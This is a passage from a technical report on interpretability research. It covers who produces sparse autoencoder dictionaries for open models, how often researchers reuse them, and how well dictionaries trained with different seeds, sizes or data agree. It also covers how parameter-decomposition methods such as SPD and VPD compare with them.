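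How concentrated dictionary production looks depends on what one counts. Google's first suite has over 2,000 dictionaries. Judging by McDougall and colleagues' list, the part of Gemma Scope 2 that covers every layer has about 7,500 more, including the versions for chat models. By number of dictionaries, Google has made over 90% of the combined total in the Google, Fudan and Qwen-Scope suites and the volunteer suite for Qwen3.8-27B.

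But many of Google's dictionaries describe the same layer at different sizes and sparsities. If each layer of a model counts once, and a base model and its chat version count as one model, Google covers 259 layers and Qwen-Scope covers 272. Llama Scope adds 32 and the Qwen3.8-27B suite adds 64, so Google has about 41% of the total. Counting layers better shows which models an outsider can study. The number of dictionaries matters more to someone who wants to compare sizes or sparsities, and there Google has few rivals.

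Many smaller producers have also built dictionaries. Neuronpedia hosts SAEs by David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 7B, and by Adam Karvonen for Qwen3. Hugging Face hosts dictionaries from the non-profit research group EleutherAI for Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Pythia and SmolLM2. *REINS-SAE*, which accompanies a conference paper on making models refuse harmful requests, has dictionaries of 20,480 latents for all 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B.

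One volunteer release, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Its maker built it to help train a small "draft" model that speeds up the large one. By the formula in the previous section, the suite would take about 17 H100-hours and cost about $50 if the maker collected activations once for all layers.

The maker kept the cost low by training each SAE on only 110 million tokens, all from coding data. Google used at least 4 billion tokens for each dictionary in its first suite. Training on fewer tokens may do less harm than expected, at least on standard tests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with about 65,000 latents for Qwen3-8B. One design trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.984 for preserving the model's predictions, compared with 0.989 for a baseline trained on 500 million. However, similar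 scores do not mean that the SAEs learned the same latents.

Even when a model is open, its developer has another advantage, which is access to the training text. McDougall and colleagues drew on the same distribution of text that Google used to train Gemma 3, and the Qwen team used Alibaba's in-house training data. Most outsiders have to use public text instead, and He and colleagues did so even inside Alibaba. Olmo is an exception because its developer publishes its datasets, so *olmo 3 7b think saes* could use samples from them.

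More producers have not brought much variety of method. Everyone in the table trained SAEs or their close relatives, and many followed recipes from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He et al. adopted Google's JumpReLU design partly because it had worked well in Gemma Scope, and they trained at the same three kinds of location in each layer. *Qwen-Scope* and the Qwen3.8-27B suite both keep a fixed number of active latents and use the extra training term that Gao et al. at OpenAI used against dead latents. The labs popularised some methods they did not invent, such as keeping only the k largest latents, which came from academic work in 2013, before OpenAI existed.

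### The lag behind the frontier

Google published Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, about a month after the first Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 came out nine months after Gemma 3. Qwen-Scope came out about a year after Qwen3, but much sooner after Qwen3.5. Gemma 4 has since been released, but Google DeepMind still presents the Gemma 3 suite as current in its documentation.

Volunteers often release dictionaries sooner than labs do. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page dates Arditi's SAEs to September 2025, a month after OpenAI released the model. An early *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* appeared in March 2026, two months before Qwen-Scope. It had 16,384 latents and covered the MLP output of one layer. Another volunteer's *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* used 200 million tokens and also covered one layer. Researchers can often find a dictionary soon after a model's release, but they usually have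 to wait for one that lets them follow a computation through every layer.

The gap in capability is harder to measure. Google DeepMind (2024) described Gemma 2 as a "lightweight family of open models", and no public suite in the table covers every layer of a model above 35 billion parameters, while Kimi is nearly 30 times that size. Parameter counts are only a rough guide, since a new small model can be better than an old large one, and Qwen3.8-27B is newer than any model in Google's suites. Still, McDougall and colleagues justified their second suite partly by arguing that more advanced models let researchers study more complex and potentially harmful behaviour. If they are right, frontier models have some behaviours that are missing from every model outsiders can study with a full suite.

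Dictionaries lag behind new models, and research can lag further. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026) studies GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The newest of these models dates from 2024 and the oldest, GPT-2, from 2019, though newer dictionary suites existed by the time of the paper. Researchers have reason to stay with an old model that has well-known dictionaries, because it makes their results easier to compare with earlier work.

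### How many papers reuse a dictionary

The largest available count comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026). They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and a library of computational-linguistics papers up to 12 October 2026, found 194 distinct candidates and kept 138 studies. Only 28 of these were mainly about dictionary design.

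They also labelled each study, and one label marks work that "uses or compares an existing dictionary" without making its construction the main contribution. At least 64 of the studies (46%) have this label. The true number may be higher because this count includes only studies that also describe or characterise latents.

It overstates reuse in another way. In the survey, REINS is labeled "existing" even though its researchers released their own SAEs, so the label includes some dictionaries of standard design that researchers trained themselves. The count also doesn't separate Gemma Scope from other suites, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating their labels as a measure of the whole field.

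A much smaller sample of seven 2026 preprints gives more detail about which suites researchers choose. The sample, drawn from three searches, includes only preprints whose methods descriptions identify the dictionaries, and excludes suite releases, surveys and one paper about attacks. Five used Gemma Scope or Gemma Scope 2, and two trained their own SAEs. The search terms included Gemma Scope or Qwen3, which biases the sample towards papers that use them, so five in seven is not an estimate of Gemma Scope's share of the field.

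The five papers depended on public suites, but not on a single producer. All of them also used Llama Scope, and four used dictionaries for GPT-2. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), for example, used Gemma Scope 2 for three of its seven models and other public SAEs for the remaining four. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) needed SAEs from outside Google's suites to compare two designs on the same Gemma models, because Google's SAEs use JumpReLU.

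The two exceptions had practical reasons to train their own dictionaries. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used Qwen3 models and appeared in January, four months before Qwen-Scope. It used EleutherAI's sparsify library with the default settings. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* varied the training data, which a ready-made dictionary does not allow.

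The January paper is weak evidence against the idea that researchers choose SAEs because free suites are available, since its researchers chose SAEs before Alibaba's suite existed. But every paper in the sample is about SAEs, so the sample cannot include anyone who would have used another method if Gemma Scope had never appeared.

Reusing existing dictionaries can also limit what an experiment shows. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, which tests methods for controlling the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. A direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, while an SAE method scored 42.3. The SAE method could use only the layers that had available dictionaries, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of layer.

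Papers on opposite sides of a dispute can also rely on shared dictionaries. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAEs helped classify text, while Kantamneni and colleagues found little advantage over strong alternatives. Both teams used public dictionaries for Gemma models, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their work on Llama 3.1 8B. A flaw in the Gemma dictionaries could therefore have affected both sets of results.

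### What free suites make possible

For small groups, a free suite saves the most work when a project needs many dictionaries. *CE-Bench* (2025), a test of how interpretable latents are, uses 93 public SAEs. *CE-Bench* says that training new ones would have added substantial computation, and that standard dictionaries made for a fairer comparison with an earlier benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025). *SAEBench* has its own SAEs of up to about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, and relies on Gemma Scope to extend the comparison to a million latents.

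Outsiders can also check the dictionaries that producers release. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether a few very large activations distort a standard measure of reconstruction error. Its main comparison covers 44 released SAEs, including some from Google, Fudan and OpenAI. Outsiders could not run that check on the closed dictionaries for Claude or GPT-4.

Using existing dictionaries can leave little computation to do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* needed at most about two GPU-hours per model for each analysis. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to test labels across languages and scripts at every layer of Gemma 3 27B. Training the 62 SAEs for its main analysis on 4 billion tokens each would have cost about $1,000 in GPU time, by the previous section's formula. A university could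 afford that, but it would also have had to build the training system and label about a million latents. Private dictionaries would not have served the paper's purpose anyway, because it aimed to test the labels that other researchers use.

A group that needs only a few small dictionaries can train them itself instead of relying on a suite. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) used an RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming graphics card, to train SAEs for several models, including Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most runs used 100 million tokens. The researchers wanted to compare different training texts, so training was part of the experiment.

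## Experiments on whether different dictionaries agree

Experiments since 2025 suggest that dictionaries agree on a core of common features but differ in many other latents, including some with clear meanings, so it may matter who makes the reference dictionary. The size of the core depends on the model, the design of the SAE and the rule for counting a match.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define an ideal, or "canonical", set of units as one that is unique (there is no other such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units can be split into smaller ones).

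### Changing only the random seed

A "seed" determines the random numbers that SAE training starts from. Early evidence suggested that the seed hardly matters. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training at three layers of GPT-2 was robust to a change of seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the initial weights differed.

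Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, about 0.7 for vectors 45 degrees apart and 0 for vectors at right angles. They paired the latents once by encoder vector, which determines when a latent fires, and once by decoder vector, which determines what it contributes. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

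By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these "orphans" are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in another dictionary fires on a few characters inside a longer word.

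Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active latents. This probably explains earlier reports of stability, which came from small L1 dictionaries.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied what the unstable latents do. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and looked for each latent of one SAE in the other 95. They compared only decoder vectors, which makes a match easier. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

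Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable and unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. Deleting unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while deleting stable ones did much more damage. Labels for unstable latents also mentioned substrings more often, at 39% compared with 11% for stable ones.

Although the unstable latents differ between runs, those from one run together span nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, so they are not just noise. Two dictionaries can agree on a region without sharing any latents. For example, given three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, every point in the plane is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of them. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a new set that reconstructs every point just as well, but each new direction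 is 60 degrees from its nearest old one, a cosine of only 0.5. If a network uses a whole plane in this way, the seed can determine which three directions the SAE finds.

Longer training does not remove the instability, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8% between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens. An L1 design cut it to 0.3%, but explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. Agreement between runs also does not prove that a latent is real, since two runs can learn the same false compound.

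Users of public suites often cannot check for seed effects. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope from the same seed. Researchers can therefore use the suite to compare dictionaries with different sizes and sparsities but not different seeds, and some of the agreement between its dictionaries may come from the shared seed.

### Changing the size

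Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope with about 16,000 and 33,000. The procedure for a small and a large SAE has four steps:

1. For each latent in the large SAE, find the most similar decoder vector in the small one.
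2. If the similarity is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma), treat the latent as novel. Otherwise, treat it as a new version of something the small SAE already has.
3. Add the novel latents to the small SAE one at a time and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Swap the remaining latents in groups, removing the old versions as the new ones go in. Without the removal, the SAE would count the same information twice.

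Both adding novel latents and making the swaps reduced the error on average. The improvement from novel latents shows that the small SAE did not capture something. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in the 768-latent SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

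To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors instead of a network's activations. It approximated each of the 49,152 decoder vectors in a GPT-2 dictionary with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with E. Given only the meta-latents' descriptions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the GPT-2 dictionary's latents are only partly combinations of simpler ones.

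The sparsity penalty favours latents that each represent a combination of features, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, but a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", needs only one active.

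### Changing the training data

The amount of training text also changes which latents an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the strict encoder-and-decoder test. For one SAE design, the share of matching latents was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to the reference. One latent from the 5-million-token SAE responded to medical topics, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared a seed. A different seed would probably have lowered the overlap further.

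Even rescaling the data can change how well an SAE recovers features. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained SAEs on artificial data with known factors, after amplifying some directions up to 100 times as much as others. Removing the amplification before training raised the average match with the true factors from 0.51 to 0.91. When they instead generated the factors in the amplified space, keeping the amplification worked better. Anyone who reuses a dictionary therefore also adopts its maker's choices of text and preprocessing.

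### A theory that predicts partial agreement

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that real dictionaries would disagree even if one correct dictionary existed. They assume that a model represents an input x as

f(x) = Az(x)

Here the M columns of A are the directions of atomic features, and z(x) gives how active each one is, with at most K active at once. If the inputs cover enough combinations, this dictionary is unique in the strong sense that any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active entries.

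Real dictionaries may have far fewer entries than there are atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom outside the m most common. The "recovery principle" says that a dictionary with m entries, the right sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common.

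The guarantee is weak, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition becomes i ≤ √(m/C). Even with C = 1, a dictionary of 131,072 latents is guaranteed to recover only the 362 most common atoms. Quadrupling the dictionary would double the number of guaranteed atoms but halve their share of the latents. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

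Training may also fail to reach the nearly optimal loss that the theorem requires. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while three other leading designs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

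Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, whereas the earlier tests used the activations of text-generating models at each token. The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and found that:

- About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE.
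- SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on different collections of text, shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that picks the directions of greatest variance, gave at most 15% and usually about 1%.
- Large SAEs had latents for both broad and narrow categories. In one case, a latent for words that start with "a" faded as dictionaries grew and narrower latents such as "ab" took over, but it came back in the largest ones.

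The fading disappeared when the team let smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest. This suggests that tight sparsity, more than size, caused the compound latents. In the example of coloured shapes, a dictionary that can use two latents at once can represent a blue square with "blue" and "square", without a separate "blue square" latent.

### Whether the results conflict

The measurements themselves are compatible. All the tests in the table use a threshold of 0.7, but they require different things of a match.

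| Study | Model | What changed | Vectors that must match | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Seed | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | Decoder | About 75% on average |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | Gemma 2 2B | 50 million or 500 million tokens | Encoder and decoder | 29% |
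| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Text collection | Decoder | 26–59% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Size, from 4,096 upwards | Decoder | 69–73% |

The 70% figure means that about 3,000 latents from a small dictionary have counterparts in all the larger ones. But 3,000 is only 2% of the largest dictionary, and the result does not show whether the other 98% would reappear in a second run. The comparison of equal-sized dictionaries trained on different text is closer to the seed experiments, and its range of 26–59% includes both of Paulo and Belrose's figures.

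Leask and colleagues doubt that a dictionary of any size gives a canonical set of features, while Peng and colleagues expect larger dictionaries with suitable sparsity to settle on stable atoms. The GPT-2 experiments give some reason to doubt that they would. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50%. Looser sparsity may therefore prevent compounds while making the result depend more on the seed. Settling the question would require varying dictionary size, sparsity and seed together on one text-generating model. Peng and colleagues list the activations inside such models as a natural next test of their theory.

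### Whether standard scores identify good dictionaries

Disagreement between dictionaries would matter less if researchers had a reliable way to pick the best one. Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual scores by comparing normal SAEs with ones whose training was deliberately restricted, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder in the same way. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8.

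The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as normal ones. In the main Gemma experiments, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal SAEs, and their labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They did as well or better on a test of editing one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others.

A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, so these dictionaries could learn a good deal, but the limit still handicaps them. With 73,728 evenly spread random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest one to any given target is typically about 84 degrees away. After the largest permitted turn, it would still be 47 degrees away, a cosine of 0.68, which is just below the usual threshold for a match.

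The fully frozen versions did worse on most tests, explaining only about 60% of the variance. One still tied with a normal SAE at classifying text with a single latent, both scoring 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores, not a judgment on SAEs.

Agreement across seeds may be a better check than label scores. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still got high label scores, but few were stable across seeds. Unlike a label score, this check requires more than one dictionary.

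Labels can also mislead when they fit most of the examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied latents that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for their main Gemma models. For each combination, they took the 100 latents with the largest difference and inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into ordinary text. This was enough to activate 45–90% of the latents, including those with small effects. In the main experiments, 23–66% showed a large effect.

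For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model wrote ordinary passages intended to activate the latent and paraphrases of reasoning intended not to activate it. Ma and colleagues judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down". The standard was strict. The search could stop after three counterexamples of each kind, so a useful but imperfect detector could fail. The result also doesn't rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents. Still, anyone who relies on a "reasoning" label in a shared dictionary may be studying a latent that detects particular phrases rather than reasoning.

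### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be worth sharing if it were useful, which researchers have tested by using dictionaries to detect known concepts. The simplest baseline is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. An SAE probe does the same with a few selected latents. The latents contain no information that the activations lack, so an SAE can help only by giving the probe better inputs.

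Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for this advantage where detection is difficult. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to an ensemble of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations, spotting poor-quality datasets and classifying text from several tokens at once, until simple baselines achieved similar results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team reports that good early results repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on the baselines.

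In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests that users disguise with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They had reason to expect SAEs to help, because a probe limited to a few interpretable latents seemed less likely than a probe on raw activations to learn quirks of the jailbreaks in its training data. On new kinds of jailbreak, the SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

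These comparisons are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept for which labelled examples exist. They provide less evidence about using SAEs to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which Peng and colleagues had recommended in an earlier paper. But disagreement between dictionaries matters most in this kind of discovery, because researchers have no labels that could reveal a missing or misleading latent.

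### Which findings depend on the dictionary

Reconstruction quality and other scores for a dictionary as a whole should mostly stay similar when the seed changes, and many stay similar even with much less training data. Findings about common concepts are fairly reliable if the concept's latent reappears across runs. Researchers can check many of these findings with a linear probe, without using a dictionary.

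Claims about a particular rare latent are much riskier. So are counts of a model's features on a subject and descriptions of how one concept divides into others, because both can change with the dictionary's size. Claims that a model lacks a feature are the riskiest. An auditor who searches a reference dictionary for a latent about concealing evidence and finds none has learned little about the model, because training with another seed, a larger dictionary or more relevant text might have produced one.

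Agreement between papers that use the same dictionary cannot reveal these errors, but training a second dictionary for a single layer is cheap. Under the earlier cost assumptions, another seed for a 262,144-latent dictionary of Gemma 3 27B would add about $150 if it reused the harvested activations. Makers of large suites could add seeds at no extra cost by training at fewer sparsity levels. Gerasimov and colleagues combined runs by pooling latents from several seeds, removing near-duplicates, keeping the most reproducible latents and training briefly. The resulting dictionary was more stable and had almost the same reconstruction quality.

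Outsiders cannot train dictionaries with new random seeds on closed models. For open-weight models, having more producers would protect the field against an unlucky training run, but training more SAEs would probably not make them outperform linear probes or stop "reasoning" latents from responding to stock phrases.

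## Tests of other ways to decompose a network

A different kind of decomposition might avoid the faults that all SAEs share. The fourth step in the argument is that work on dictionaries leaves too little money, compute and attention to develop these alternatives. Work since 2025 only partly supports this. Researchers extended parameter decomposition from toy networks to a complete but tiny language model. In late 2026, several groups returned to studying single neurons, which need no trained dictionary. Much of this work comes from Goodfire, which also trained the dictionaries for the largest open-weight models.

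### The argument for splitting weights

A dictionary treats a layer's activations as a single sum of features. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a network for which this cannot work. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals as points in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies.

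The activations equal a weighted sum of animal directions and also a weighted sum of attribute directions, so adding the two sums gives twice the activations. A dictionary could hold all 1,050 directions at half strength, but then no latent would have the value that a circuit uses. A circuit that depends only on size would also seem to depend on every active animal.

One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that a circuit for elephant facts would still be very hard to recognise in a diagram of fifty attributes. Splitting the weights avoids the choice between attributes and animals, because each circuit's own weights determine which directions it reads.

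### How parameter decomposition works

A network's weights form one long list of numbers, θ. Parameter decomposition writes this list as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and looks for components that are simple, and few of which matter for any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Training minimises three things:

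- the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components;
- the change in the network's output when it runs on only the k components that seem to matter most for an input, judged by gradients;
- the complexity of those components, measured by how many independent directions their weight matrices read and write.

APD recovered the known mechanisms, up to a small error, in three toy networks. One was the superposition model from Elhage and colleagues, and another had mechanisms that spanned several layers. The third appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its better-than-expected performance to noise that mixed the inputs. The advantage vanished without the mixing, so the test provides little evidence about whether APD can untangle computations in superposition.

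APD could not scale, because each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The results also depended heavily on the choice of k, and gradients can be a poor guide to what a component does. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems with a method known as SPD. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

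where each piece reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. A matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 weights, but a rank-one piece of it has only 1,536 numbers. A mechanism that spans several directions or layers then has to be reassembled from its pieces.

SPD also replaces the choice of k. Small trained networks give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. The method then multiplies the piece by

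m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays. A piece with g = 0 may stay, shrink or vanish, and the output should not change in any of these cases. Training penalises changes in the output and also penalises high values of g.

The random removals detect decompositions that only look right. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by 2, and a decomposition writes that weight as 2 + 5 − 5. Removing the last two pieces together leaves 2x, so the first piece seems to be enough. Removing only the −5 gives 7x, which shows that the 5 and −5 are not unused parts of the network.

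SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones on which APD had failed in practice. Bushnaq and Braun did most of this work at Apollo Research, but they and Sharkey were at Goodfire by the time the paper appeared in June 2025. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another version, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which looks for components that rebuild each example's gradient instead of the network's weights.

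### A complete language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the approach to a complete language model for the first time. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 400 times fewer than Gemma 3 27B. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an optimiser that searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage, because random removals seldom find it. It also penalises pieces that the model needs often, which makes training more likely to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs.

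VPD split 24 weight matrices, everything except the word embeddings, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of them were used, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. Keeping only the needed pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training. Random removals gave a loss of 2.84, which the original had reached after 27% of its training.

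By the same measure, Gao and colleagues' SAE retained a tenth at a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaces almost all of the model it was applied to. But the two models differ enormously in size, and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders on the same small model. With each method's usual training objective, VPD gave lower loss at the same sparsity. That advantage disappeared when all the methods had matching objectives, although the transcoders did worse than VPD when the test differed from their training. When the team ignored pieces with very low importance, language-model judges rated VPD's pieces about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

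VPD has the clear advantage of avoiding the splitting of latents seen in larger dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of pieces, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every latent they were given. VPD avoids splitting because unneeded pieces may switch on in any combination, so narrow near-duplicates would often switch on together and spoil the output.

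VPD also works on attention layers, which many dictionary methods handle poorly. An attention layer moves information between tokens through several parallel units called heads. In the second layer, one pair of pieces directed attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same kind barely changed it. An analysis that treated each head separately would have missed this shared mechanism.

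The evidence that VPD helps people control models is weaker. The team rewrote one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". A standard form of light fine-tuning, given 947 examples, did this with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The team had also chosen emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal only with them.

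A later experiment used parameter components to remove a model's German while preserving its other languages. Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, expected VPD to beat SAEs but asked whether an SAE would have achieved the same thing.

The decomposition can also fail under a long search for damaging removals. The KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces still matter a great deal.

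Complete robustness may be the wrong goal. Suppose 100 unused pieces each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Their effects cancel, but an optimiser that removes only the downward half raises the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues would still count those pieces as unused, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

The choice affects what readers can learn from the resulting circuits. A circuit of 14 pieces reproduced the model's prediction of a closing angle bracket, but it failed completely when an optimiser chose which of the other pieces to restore. For a closely related prediction, a circuit selected to withstand such choices had 162 pieces. The smaller circuit is easier to read, but it leaves out much of what the network does.

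### What it costs to split weights

VPD's final training run used about 13 billion tokens. The network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. The run needed about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, counted the same way as for dictionaries, which takes about 60 H100-hours and costs $200. Almost anyone could afford this, but it is about four times the compute that trained the analysed model. Training one SAE per layer of Gemma 3 27B takes 0.2% of the compute that trained Gemma.

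If the number of tokens and the cost per parameter stayed the same, VPD on a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 26,000 H100-hours, or nearly $80,000, which is comparable to the cost of a large dictionary suite. The real cost could be much higher. Bushnaq and colleagues expect deeper models to need more search steps, and three of the method's settings usually need extensive tuning. They list better search and better importance predictions as ways to apply the method to larger models, which suggests that technical limits are as much of an obstacle as money.

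In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) scaled to larger models by training on one matrix at a time. Their method, ASPD, uses one sparse code both to reconstruct the model's activations, as in an SAE, and to select which rank-one pieces of the weight matrix are active. The active pieces must reproduce that matrix's own output, so training does not have to trace effects through all the later layers.

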